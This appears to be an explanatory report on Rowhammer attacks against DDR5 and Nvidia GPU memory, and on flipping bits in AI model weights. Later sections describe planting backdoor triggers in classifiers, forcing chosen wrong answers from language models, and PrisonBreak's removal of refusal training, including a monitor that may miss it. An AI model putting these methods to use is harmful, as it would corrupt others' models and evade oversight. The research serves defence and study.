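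The result covers one memory manufacturer and two older generations of Intel server processors, Skylake and Cascade Lake. Intel considered the problem out of scope. ECC still makes an attack slower and riskier, since a wrong guess can crash the machine and alert its operator, but a determined attacker sharing the machine could get past it. GPUThor has since defeated ECC on GPUs too.

### On-die ECC, refresh management and Phoenix

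DDR5 chips also have built-in error correction, called on-die ECC. Manufacturers added it because some cells this small are faulty from the start, and correcting them silently means throwing away fewer chips. It typically stores eight check bits for every 128 data bits, which is enough to repair one flip but not to detect every pair of flips. The small code above would have the same weakness without its overall check. Flips in positions 5 and 6 would give a total of 3, so the chip would "repair" position 3 and leave three bits wrong.

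The DDR5 standard also introduced refresh management, in which the memory controller sends extra commands when activations become frequent. These commands give the chip the time it needs to refresh potential victim rows, but the manufacturer still has to design a way for the chip to count activations and identify those rows.

DDR5 resisted Rowhammer well at first. ZenHammer, a 2024 attack on computers with AMD processors, flipped bits in seven of ten DDR4 modules but in only one of ten DDR5 modules, according to SecurityWeek. In response, AMD recommended ECC memory, a higher refresh rate and processors that support refresh management. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* describes a widespread belief, encouraged by manufacturers' secrecy about their defences, that DDR5 had effectively solved Rowhammer.

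*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that DDR5 in ordinary use resisted attacks through an improved version of TRR, not through refresh management commands. This version had fewer blind spots, and they were spread over many refresh intervals. To exploit them, an attack had to stay synchronised with thousands of refreshes. The Phoenix attack does this by detecting when it has lost synchronisation and correcting itself.

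The Phoenix attack flipped bits in all 15 memory modules tested, and took full control of a standard desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. Notebookcheck reports that page tables were vulnerable on every module, the keys that protect remote logins on 73%, and sudo, the Linux program that grants administrator rights, on 33%. The research group at ETH Zürich said it had also "proved that on-die ECC does not stop RowHammer" (quoted in The Hacker News, *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds*, 2025).

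All the modules came from SK Hynix, and Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the team used only one generation of AMD processor. To test another manufacturer's memory, the team would have had to reverse engineer another secret defence. According to SecurityWeek, the team warned against assuming that other brands are safe, but it has not shown that Phoenix works on them.

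### AMD slows down DDR5

Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix in the team's tests and reduced performance by 8.4%. About 165,000 activations would still fit in each window by the earlier calculation. The extra refreshes therefore probably worked by disrupting this particular attack, and a better pattern might still succeed.

AMD made a different change. On 29 October 2026, Antipov (2026) reported that new start-up software for Ryzen desktop computers had switched their memory to "Mixed Refresh Mode" by default. The article is titled *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* ("Security at someone else's expense. AMD slowed down DDR5 to protect against a hypothetical attack"). Antipov cites an AMD notice confirming that the company had released software to enable the mode as a defence against Rowhammer.

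The notice was already more than a year old. AMD's *Security is a Priority*, the company's list of security notices, dates it to 15 September 2025, when Phoenix became public, and lists an update on 23 February 2026. The new default also predates October. Mujtaba's *ASUS Intros New BIOS For Its AM5 800 & 600-Series Motherboards* reports that it arrived with version 1.2.8.0 of AMD's start-up code, which AMD scheduled for release to manufacturers on 25 November 2025. Many owners would have noticed it only when a later update reached their computer.

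Antipov is right that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack in a real incident. But a flipped bit triggers no alert and can cause what looks like an ordinary crash, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none have happened. Home computers are also less attractive targets than cloud servers, where strangers share memory.

The evidence for a serious slowdown is also weak. Antipov cites no measurements of the new mode and warns that the 8.4% figure does not apply to it, because AMD uses a different mechanism. A guide that Mujtaba quotes recommends the old mode for games but calls the differences "typically marginal". Standard DDR5 timings also suggest a small difference. Ordinary refresh blocks the memory 7.6% of the time, and the standard's finer-grained refresh, which splits the work into shorter, more frequent commands, blocks it about 8.2% of the time.

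The better-documented harm is instability. The old mode ignored some refresh timings that enthusiasts set by hand when tuning their memory. The new mode uses them, so settings that had worked for years could now crash programs or stop the computer from starting. Owners can correct the timings, or return to the old mode and lose the protection.

### Counting every activation

Per-row activation counting (PRAC), a recent addition to the DDR5 standard, gives every row its own counter. The chip stores each counter in the row itself, so it doesn't need a separate table, and an attacker can't use decoy rows to keep another row from being counted. The Phoenix team expects counters like these to stop Rowhammer completely.

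Each time a row closes, the chip reads that row's counter, adds one and writes it back. When the count reaches a set limit, the chip sends an alert to the memory controller. The controller may activate rows up to three more times over the next 180 nanoseconds. It then sends one, two or four refresh management commands, during which the chip refreshes the rows neighbouring the aggressor and resets the aggressor's counter.

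The counting slows ordinary work. According to *PVAC*, the wait between closing one row and opening another rises from 16 to 36 nanoseconds. Other steps become shorter, so the minimum time between activations rises only from 48 to 52 nanoseconds. Programs that often switch rows still run more slowly.

Exact counting does not stop every attack. In a feinting attack, the attacker brings many rows close to the limit together. The chip can deal with only a few at a time, so the attacker drops each row the chip has dealt with and concentrates on the rest. The last rows can receive more activations than the limit was meant to allow. Designers can calculate the worst case and lower the limit to match, but this causes more alerts.

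Another problem can arise without an attacker. A refresh activates a row, so PRAC counts it, but an ordinary refresh doesn't reset the counter. In a model with the limit set at 64, the counters in idle memory reach that limit after about two seconds. Refreshing one row's neighbours then raises their counters too, which can set off more alerts, and the usable bandwidth falls from 92% to 21%. An attacker could cause this sooner by adding activations. The lost bandwidth harms availability but doesn't break isolation.

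Alerts might also leak information. Four refresh management commands block memory for 1.4 microseconds, long enough for another program to detect. Kim, Baek and colleagues warn that such delays can reveal a defence's internal state, which an attacker could use to choose the next accesses. The delays also depend on which rows other programs use, so a defence that protects the clinic's data from corruption could leak information about that data.

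*PVAC*, published in April 2026, proposes counting the disturbance each victim row receives instead of how often each aggressor row is activated. Activating a row restores its charge, so its own counter resets to zero, while its neighbours' counters go up by one. Under this scheme, ordinary refreshes clear the counters, so idle memory never reaches the limit.

Counting disturbances at the victim row also allows a higher limit. Suppose a victim can withstand 500 disturbances and rows up to two places away can affect it, giving it four possible aggressors. PRAC counts each aggressor separately, so it has to stop each one at 125 in case all four are active. A counter on the victim adds up the disturbances from all four, so its limit can be close to 500.

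PVAC keeps its counters in a separate part of the chip and updates them while the memory does other work, which avoids PRAC's longer timings. Chronus, an earlier proposal, does the same but still counts aggressors. MOAT and QPRAC keep PRAC's longer timings, and MOAT also lengthens each refresh from 295 to 410 nanoseconds. In the PVAC team's evaluation, PVAC was faster and used less energy than all three. Manufacturers would have to change their chip layouts to use it.

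PVAC's security analysis leaves out RowPress and ColumnDisturb, which a count of activations in nearby rows can miss. Even a perfect count protects a row only if the limit it is compared with is low enough. In *DejaVu*, Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) tested 112 DDR4 chips and found that the threshold for ordinary hammering depends on what a row held before its current data. Inverting every bit in a row lowered the threshold by about 3% on average, but by as much as 28% in the worst row. Lowering the limit by 20% to allow for this reduced performance by 6.3% on average across defences including PRAC, and would still leave that worst row unprotected.

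## Rowhammer on the GPUs that run AI

The clinic's AI model runs mostly on a GPU, which has its own memory. Workstation cards and some cloud cards use GDDR, memory chips that sit around the GPU's processor. Larger data centre cards, such as Nvidia's A100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks chips on top of each other. Both are kinds of DRAM, so their cells leak charge too.

In 2025, a team at the University of Toronto became the first to show Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. They flipped bits on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Four more attacks followed in 2026, and the latest can take control of the whole computer even with error correction switched on.

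### Why GPU memory was harder to hammer

An attacker has to alternate between rows in the same bank, and so needs to know which addresses share a bank. Nvidia doesn't publish this layout, and its GPUs hide physical addresses even from programs with administrator rights. *GPUHammer* describes how the Toronto team recovered the layout by timing pairs of reads. Reading two different rows in the same bank takes longer, because the memory has to close one row before opening the other.

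The first measurements were ambiguous because some memory chips are farther from the GPU's cores than others, and distance alone made read times vary from 280 to 370 nanoseconds. The team got clear results by comparing only addresses with similar delays. For programs that used almost all of the memory, the layout stayed the same after a restart, so an attacker could reuse the map.

Reading GPU memory also takes about 300 nanoseconds, around four times as long as on an ordinary processor. The A6000 refreshes every row within 23 milliseconds, compared with 32 for DDR5. A single thread (one sequence of instructions) could make only about 106,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. The card's Target Row Refresh (TRR) could track 16 rows per bank, so the attack had to activate at least 17. Dividing 106,000 activations among 20 rows gives each about 5,000, well below the 12,300 needed to flip a bit.

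The team made up for the slow reads by running many threads in parallel, with short pauses to stay in step with the refreshes. The attack reached 393,000 activations per refresh window, or about 16,400 for each of 24 rows, which was enough to pass the threshold. After 30 hours of hammering per bank, eight bits had flipped across four banks of the A6000. The same method flipped no bits on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

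Another obstacle is that a GPU merges some requests for data in the same row, so a program that asks for a row several times may activate it only once. *GPUHammer* avoided this by activating every row equally often, but as a result most of its activations went to decoy rows.

### Sharing a GPU with a stranger

Whether the stranger can damage the clinic's data in GPU memory depends on how the cloud company divides the GPU. With time-slicing, customers take turns on the whole GPU. The default turn in some widely used tools is 250 milliseconds, long enough for about ten refresh windows. A customer's data can stay in memory between turns, so the stranger's rows may be next to the clinic's. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run at once and also leaves their data in the same memory.

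The Toronto team demonstrated its attack with time-slicing. The victim's program used a memory manager that immediately reassigns freed memory to the next program that requests it, so the attacker could release memory containing a known weak cell and wait for the victim's AI model to be loaded there. Flipping one bit there was enough to ruin the model's accuracy.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), another Nvidia feature, gives each customer separate channels to the memory chips. Nvidia's confidential computing mode gives one customer the whole GPU. According to *GPUHammer*, both prevent this kind of tampering because data from different customers never share a memory bank. This separation doesn't rule out attacks on a customer's own page tables, and the team's next paper lists those attacks as "unknown" for both settings.

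### Corrupting the GPU's page tables

A GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory. Three attacks in 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, corrupted these tables instead of the victim's data. As in Seaborn and Dullien's attack on main memory, a flipped bit lets the attacker edit a page table and so reach any GPU memory, including other customers' data.

Getting a page table next to rows the attacker controls was difficult. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how Nvidia's driver, the software the operating system uses to control the GPU, places these tables. The driver stores them in 2-megabyte regions and puts the first region far from ordinary data. It puts a new region among the data only when the first is full.

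A region can hold 131,072 entries of 16 bytes each. Each entry normally covers 2 megabytes of data, so filling the region would take 256 gigabytes, more than five times the A6000's memory. The team got the driver to use smaller pages, which reduced the amount needed to 1 gigabyte.

The attacker also has to know when the driver creates a new region, and a timing side channel reveals this. If GPU memory is almost full, creating a region forces the GPU to move other data to main memory, and the delay is easy to measure. An attacker who frees the right page at that moment can get the driver to place the new page tables on a known weak cell.

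Lin and colleagues found 34 bit flips in six banks of an A6000. Nine could redirect a page table entry in a way useful to an attacker, and each of those took about three hours to find. With one of them, the attacker could take over the GPU's memory in 17 seconds on average.

### Keys, model weights and library code

The team first used this access to steal encryption keys from cuPQC, an Nvidia library for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A key stayed in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, but copying all the memory took more than ten seconds. The attacker therefore narrowed the search to about 100 pages that the library was likely to use, then copied from those when the victim's program started. This captured the complete private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

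AI model weights are much easier to steal because they stay in memory for as long as the model is running. Copying a language model with about 16 gigabytes of weights took around a minute and a half. Lin and colleagues used simple statistics for each layer to identify which of four families the model came from, even after its owner had trained it further. The margin was sometimes narrow. Mistral models scored 1.00 against their own family's reference and 0.94 against Llama 2's. The team did not try to rebuild a working model from the stolen weights.

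An attacker can also change the code that a model uses. The team disabled one of 5,436 candidate branches in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for the matrix arithmetic behind most AI models. A branch is an instruction that can send the program to a different place in the code. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. Their running time changed by less than 7%.

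An owner would soon notice this attack because almost every answer would be wrong, though the cause could be hard to find. Lin and colleagues call it stealthy because the weights remain intact and owners can't normally inspect code on the GPU. The conference reviewers observed that the demonstrations on keys and models add little, since someone who can read and write all GPU memory can obviously attack both. They were also concerned that the team had shown real bit flips and a complete takeover on only one GPU.

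### Why the IOMMU did not stop GPUBreach

All three attacks could then take over the host, the computer that contains the GPU. Each GPU page table entry has a field that indicates whether the page is in GPU memory or main memory. An attacker who controls the entry can change this field to make the GPU read or write main memory.

If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can reach all of main memory, including the kernel's memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge needed it off to gain root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. This condition is realistic because Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, often leaves the IOMMU off by default.

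With the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach only memory that the driver has set aside for it, including buffers for exchanging messages. This access was enough for GPUBreach. A trusted controller on the GPU normally writes these messages and includes the number of parts in each. The driver copied that many parts into a space meant for 16 without checking the number.

The attacker changed the number to 17, so the driver copied past the end of the space and overwrote some of its own pointers. This let the attacker write four bytes anywhere in the kernel's memory, which was enough to change the record of which user the attacker's program belonged to and give the program root access.

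The IOMMU worked correctly, since the GPU wrote only where it had permission. The attack used Rowhammer to reach an ordinary buffer overflow in the driver. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. Nvidia could fix this by making the driver treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted, although the attacker would still control the GPU's memory. The attack also needs a separate side channel to learn where the kernel is in memory.

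### GPUThor: hundreds of times as many flips

Switching on error-correcting code (ECC) stopped all of these attacks because they flipped too few bits. On the A6000, GPUHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach produced between 16 and 45 bit flips per gigabyte. GDDRHammer, which hammered both sides of a victim row, produced 758. The best attacks on DDR4 memory had reached 550,000.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, closed most of that gap by activating aggressor rows more often than decoys. Earlier attempts on GPUs had helped little, probably because the GPU merged the repeated requests. The team confirmed the merging by timing requests. Nine separate activations took 484 nanoseconds, but nine requests that included repeats from the same group of threads took only 469, so some had not activated a row. The team then found a way to repeat requests without the GPU merging them.

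It also found that TRR in these cards refreshed suspected victims only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, so an attack could hammer the aggressors for longer before it needed decoys to divert TRR. Together, the two findings let an attack increase aggressor activations per refresh window from about 16,400 to as many as 110,000, which is nearly nine times the lowest threshold on the A6000.

The team hammered four banks on each of four cards, all from Nvidia's Ampere generation, with ECC off:

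| Card | Flips using GPUHammer | Flips using GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Words with two flips | Words with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |

The words here are 16 bytes long. Four banks hold only a quarter or half of a gigabyte, so the figures per gigabyte assume that the rest of each card is equally vulnerable. The A5000 had by far the most flips per gigabyte, but its weakest cell needed 15,800 activations to flip, more than the weakest cell on any of the other cards. A card's lowest threshold therefore doesn't indicate how many other cells will flip when an attacker can far exceed that number of activations.

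More flips also make an attack much faster. With ECC off, finding a suitable flip and taking over the A6000's memory took 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method, but 1.1 minutes using GPUThor's.

### Why ECC fails when flips are plentiful

Nvidia doesn't publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused that the code adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data, repairs one flip and detects two. On-die ECC in DDR5 has the same ratio of check bits to data and misses some pairs of flips, so Nvidia's code may be more complicated or may miss some too. In either case, words with two or three flips are the dangerous ones. Across the four cards, 387 words had two flips and 2 had three.

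A simple estimate, made here and not taken from the paper, shows why these words appeared. Suppose *n* flips land at random among *N* words. There are about *n*²/2 pairs of flips, and the chance that both flips in a pair land in the same word is 1/*N*. There are about *n*³/6 groups of three, and the chance that all three share a word is 1/*N*². The four banks of the A5000 hold 16.78 million words, so about 94,400 flips should produce:

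- words with two flips: 94,400² ÷ (2 × 16.78 million) ≈ 266
- words with three flips: 94,400³ ÷ (6 × (16.78 million)²) ≈ 0.5

The team observed 306 and 2. Random scatter accounts for most of the double flips. The excess could arise if some rows or banks are weaker than others.

By the same formula, GPUHammer's 658 flips in those banks would produce only about 0.013 words with two flips, which is why ECC had worked before. GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips, which raises the expected number of words with two flips by a factor of about 20,000 and words with three flips by a factor of about three million. ECC is very effective against rare, scattered errors, but its protection weakens disproportionately as flips become more common.

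### Crashes and root access with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn on ECC. When they hammered four banks, ECC detected 94 errors that it couldn't correct. It also miscorrected one triple bit flip without reporting an error.

Each detected error stops every program on the card and makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it. The attack caused about one crash an hour, so if each recovery took 18 minutes, the GPU would be out of service about five and a half hours a day. This makes the GPU less available but doesn't break the isolation between programs. The card also replaces a memory row with a spare after each such error, but each bank has only eight spares. After 18 hours of hammering, the A6000 reported a failure that makes it eligible for replacement under warranty, so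 a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card.

The attack also broke isolation. After ECC detects a double flip, the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program running on the GPU. During that time, the GPU can still use a corrupted page table entry. The attacker prepares a page table in advance at the address where the corrupted entry is expected to point, then uses the entry to give the attacker's program on the host root privileges. This takes less than a millisecond, and the program keeps those privileges after the GPU crashes. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this attack. This version works only with the IOMMU off, because 10 milliseconds isn't long enough for GPUBreach's attack on the driver.

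The triple flip didn't crash anything, so the attacker had time to use GPUBreach's method to gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. This is the most serious result, but it depends on one triple flip. If flips were randomly distributed, only about 0.03 triple flips would be expected in four banks of the A6000, so the team may have been lucky, or weak cells may cluster more than they would by chance.

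Finding suitable flips without causing crashes took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. The team had sole use of the card, which made the memory layout predictable. The team has not shown that one cloud customer can take over another's data with ECC on.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000, although the A5000's many multi-bit flips suggest that card would be an easier target.

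### Nvidia's advice and the cost of following it

Nvidia first responded in July 2025 by recommending ECC, a reasonable defence against the attacks known at the time. The company said in its notice that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The advice covered workstation and data centre products from seven families, from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

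The Toronto team told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and Nvidia published a new notice on 21 August, four days before the paper came out. A driver update alone won't fully fix the problem. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU, and it advises customers with stricter security needs to use data centre products. It also tells operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how they share GPUs. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, passed Nvidia's advice on to its members.

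According to OSG, Nvidia advises that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. The IOMMU blocks the version of the attack that uses double flips, but the triple-flip version gave root access with the IOMMU on, so operators shouldn't rely on it to block every version.

Monitoring can reveal an attack, since hammering normally causes many corrected errors before it produces one useful to the attacker. But the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the attacker can use it too, because ordinary programs can read it. A program also takes longer to finish when ECC repairs an error (7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 in one test), which helps the attacker find weak cells.

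ECC uses about 6% of a GDDR card's memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. In *GPUHammer*, it reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. This gives cloud companies a reason to leave it off. *GPUBreach* found two unnamed providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Customers of the provider in the GPUThor tests couldn't follow Nvidia's advice to turn ECC on.

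Nvidia could make these attacks harder by changing its driver to keep page tables away from memory that ordinary programs can hammer. This would protect the page tables but not other customers' data. A stronger error-correcting code, or the per-row activation counters that DDR5 has begun to adopt, would address the bit flips themselves, but both require new hardware, so the cards already in use will remain vulnerable.

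### HBM, GDDR7 and newer cards

GPUThor flipped bits only on Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6, though GeForge also flipped bits on a consumer card, the GeForce RTX 3060. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on the A30 (HBM2), the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X) and several GDDR6 cards from the newer Ada generation, but got no flips. They also got none on two other Ampere cards with GDDR6, the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, so a card's generation and memory type aren't enough to tell whether it is vulnerable.

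These results don't prove that the other cards are safe. The team tested only 1 gigabyte of memory on each, using patterns developed for the TRR in the vulnerable cards, and different versions of TRR might need different patterns. Earlier Rowhammer tests on laboratory equipment flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, but nobody has shown an ordinary program on a GPU doing the same.

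The A100 has attracted particular concern because so many companies have trained AI models on it. GPUHammer found no flips in the A100's HBM2e memory, and GPUThor doesn't list the A100 among the cards it tested. GPUThor argues that the A100's ECC would also fail against three flips in one word, so an attacker who could cause them could still gain root access. The A100 can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which would prevent many of the crashes but not a silent triple flip.

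GDDR7 and HBM3, the memory in many newer cards, have on-die ECC. The Next Web reports that the team found no flips on GDDR7, but the paper lists no card with GDDR7 or HBM3. Even a test that found no flips would be hard to interpret, because on-die ECC corrects single flips before the data reaches a program. Phoenix got past on-die ECC in DDR5, so on-die ECC in GPU memory does not rule out an attack.

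The Toronto team planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, which would let other researchers test more cards. It is unclear whether the release went ahead. As of early December, there were no known reports of anyone using the code in a real attack or to find other vulnerable GPUs.

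## Changing an AI model by flipping bits in its weights

An attacker who can flip bits in memory can do harm without taking over the machine, because that memory also holds the clinic's AI model. The model consists mostly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that its developers set by training it. To read a scan, the model multiplies the incoming values by its weights, adds up the results and passes them on through many layers. If a weight changes, the model calculates with the new value.

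### Why some bits matter more than others

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent *e*, and ten give the mantissa *m*, a fraction between 0 and 1. Apart from a few special cases, the weight equals

±2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14 (01110 in binary) and a mantissa of 0, because 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. If the top exponent bit flips, 01110 becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. If the weight is multiplied by an input of 0.1 and added to a sum of perhaps a thousand similar terms, the flip raises its contribution from 0.05 to about 3,277, much larger than all the other terms combined.

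Other models use quantization, which reduces the number of bits per weight. They store weights as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127 and multiply them by a scale factor to get the values used in the calculation. With a scale factor of 1/128, a weight of 0.5 is the integer 64, or 01000000. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives −64, a weight of −0.5. No flip can move the weight outside the range from −1 to just under 1.

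| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.5 | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|
| First (the sign) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second (the top exponent bit in floating point) | 32,768 | 0 |
| Last | 0.5005 | 0.508 |

The direction of the flip also matters, because the top exponent bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2, which includes most weights. Only a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1 can therefore cause the huge jump. In 32-bit floating point and bfloat16, two other common formats, which have eight exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, which can make the calculation fail with an error.

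### Destroying a model's accuracy

The simplest goal is to make the model useless. *GPUHammer* did this with real bit flips on an RTX A6000 with ECC off. It targeted five image classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and store their weights as 16-bit numbers. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of the other four fell about as low.

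These figures are the worst of 50 attempts on each model, each flipping a bit in a different weight. Reporting the worst result doesn't exaggerate the danger much, because eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the models' accuracy on average. All 50 attempts took about half an hour.

The position of the bit within a weight mattered far more than the choice of weight. Two of the four weak cells that the team tried lined up with the top exponent bit, and both ruined every model. The other two lined up with mantissa bits and always changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. By luck, none of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models in that format escaped serious damage. A longer search might have found one that did.

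### Planting a hidden trigger

A backdoored model is harder to detect than a ruined one, because it works normally unless its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. At the clinic, such a model might read every scan correctly except those with a faint mark in one corner, which it would always report as healthy.

*TBT* (2019) presented the first attack to plant a backdoor by flipping bits in a model already in use. The attack needed 84 flips in a small image classifier, and the paper assumed that Rowhammer could flip any bit the attacker wanted. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) was the first to carry out the whole attack on real hardware.

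Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of flips to one. Their attack, OneFlip, changes one weight moderately and uses the trigger to amplify the effect. In their example, a flip changes a weight in the last layer from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image, this weight multiplies a signal of about 0.1, so the flip adds less than 0.1 to the score of the attacker's chosen category. The trigger is a faint pattern designed to raise that signal to 10, so that the weight contributes 15, which is usually enough to make that category win.

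Across four image classifiers with 32-bit weights, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06 percentage points. On a set of small photographs in ten categories, the trigger and the flip together succeeded 99.96% of the time. The trigger alone succeeded 14% of the time, and the flip alone succeeded 10% of the time, the same as chance.

Li and colleagues flipped bits in real DDR3 and DDR4 memory on two desktop computers and confirmed that the same cells remained vulnerable after a restart. They give no separate success rate for real memory, and their averages describe what happens when only the intended bit flips.

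### The other bits that flip

Hammering a row can flip any of its weak cells, so an attacker who wants one flip may get several. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, argue that the designs of earlier attacks did not account for which bits a particular chip will flip. *Don't Knock!* had already criticised earlier work for assuming perfect precision, but its own method planned for only one flip in each 4-kilobyte page of weights.

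Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on three DDR4 modules, one from each major manufacturer. The accuracy of VGG-16, an image classifier, on ordinary images fell from 93% to 75%, 53% and 67%. The trigger worked between 70% and 86% of the time. An owner would probably notice such a large drop in accuracy, so the backdoor would no longer be hidden.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip. The team hammered each target for 500 refresh cycles to make the flips repeatable. Shorter hammering might have caused fewer unwanted flips, but it would also have made the intended flip less reliable.

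ROBBIN starts from a map of a module's weak cells and counts every flip as part of the attack. On all three real memory modules, its trigger worked about 90% of the time, while accuracy stayed above 83%. It used far more flips than OneFlip. With 8-bit weights, it took 70 to 86 flips in ResNet-20, a small classifier, and up to 434 in VGG-16.

The 90% figure overstates the effect of the flips, because ROBBIN's trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the image, already fooled the unaltered ResNet-20 model 49% of the time with 32-bit weights and 62% with 8-bit weights. On one module, the flips raised these rates to 90% and 95%. They also lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, far more than the 0.06 reported for OneFlip. Planting a trigger is therefore possible on real memory, but the trigger is harder to hide than the OneFlip results suggest.

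### Making a language model give chosen wrong answers

In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried to change a language model's answers to particular questions without changing the rest of its behaviour. After the attack, Qwen3-8B answered William Henry Harrison when asked about the first US president and Mount Chimborazo when asked about the world's highest mountain. This took three bit flips with bfloat16 weights and four with 8-bit weights. The attack took 13 or 14 flips on Llama-3.1-8B and seven on a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model.

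Plausible wrong answers were much easier to produce than arbitrary ones. Making Qwen3-8B give the arbitrary answers "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 bit flips and damaged its other abilities more.

Even when the altered model gave plausible answers, the attack had probably reduced its general knowledge. The altered 8-bit Qwen3-8B scored 76% on a reading comprehension test and 81% on mathematics, but only 48% on factual questions. Guo and colleagues don't list scores for the unaltered model, but the same model scored 68% on the factual test after a different attack with 50 flips, so the loss was probably at least 20 percentage points. It is therefore doubtful that the attack leaves unrelated answers almost untouched, as claimed, and a test with only two target questions is too small to settle the matter.

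The evidence from real memory is also limited. The team describes using Rowhammer on DDR3 and DDR4 computers but reports no separate success rate for them. Its DDR3 computer had 8 gigabytes of memory, about half of what an 8-billion-weight model needs at 16 bits per weight. The published scores probably therefore come from models altered in software.

### Weakening refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. This safety training adjusts the model's weights, so changing the weights can undo it. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten open models, each with 1.5 billion to 70 billion 16-bit weights. They gave each model 159 harmful requests and used an automatic classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful.

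They first simulated the attack, assuming that every bit they wanted could flip. With 5 to 25 flips, the average share of harmful answers rose from 9% to 90%, while average accuracy on general tests fell by 2.3 percentage points. They then attacked five of the models with real flips on an RTX A6000:

| Model | Harmful answers before the attack | After simulated flips | After real flips | Change in general accuracy after real flips (percentage points) |
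|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 12% | 94% (5 flips) | 91% (19 flips) | −2.5 |
| Llama2-13B | 3% | 86% (18 flips) | 77% (20 flips) | −2.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 6% | 87% (20 flips) | 70% (25 flips) | −6.0 |
| Tulu3-8B | 8% | 87% (13 flips) | 81% (20 flips) | −2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 14% | 93% (25 flips) | 69% (24 flips) | −2.4 |

This is the best evidence that Rowhammer can weaken a language model's refusals. The GPU had only ten known weak cells, and the attack used two of them, moving different parts of the model onto those same cells in turn. The attack needed ECC to be off and relied on memory-sharing software that made the model's location predictable.

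The success rates depend on the classifier, which can overcount harmful answers. When Coalson and colleagues tested a cruder attack, they found that the classifier often labeled repetitive nonsense as harmful. They report that their own attack mostly produced coherent answers, so the error is probably smaller for that attack.

Neither size nor extra safety training made much difference. In simulation, 18 flips made the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model answer 98% of the harmful requests. The Vicuna models, which had the simplest safety training, needed 5 to 20 flips, and the others needed 13 to 25.

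The attack also doesn't seem to erase the model's recognition of harmful requests. Earlier research had found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. In the model that Coalson and colleagues examined, this pattern stayed almost as strong after the attack, although the model refused much less often. A monitor based only on this pattern might therefore miss the change.

### What the attacker needs to know

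For all of these attacks except *GPUHammer*, the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the weights to work out in advance which flips will have the desired effect. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker must also run a program on the same machine. Coalson and colleagues think an attacker could realistically have this knowledge because many services run models whose weights anyone can download.

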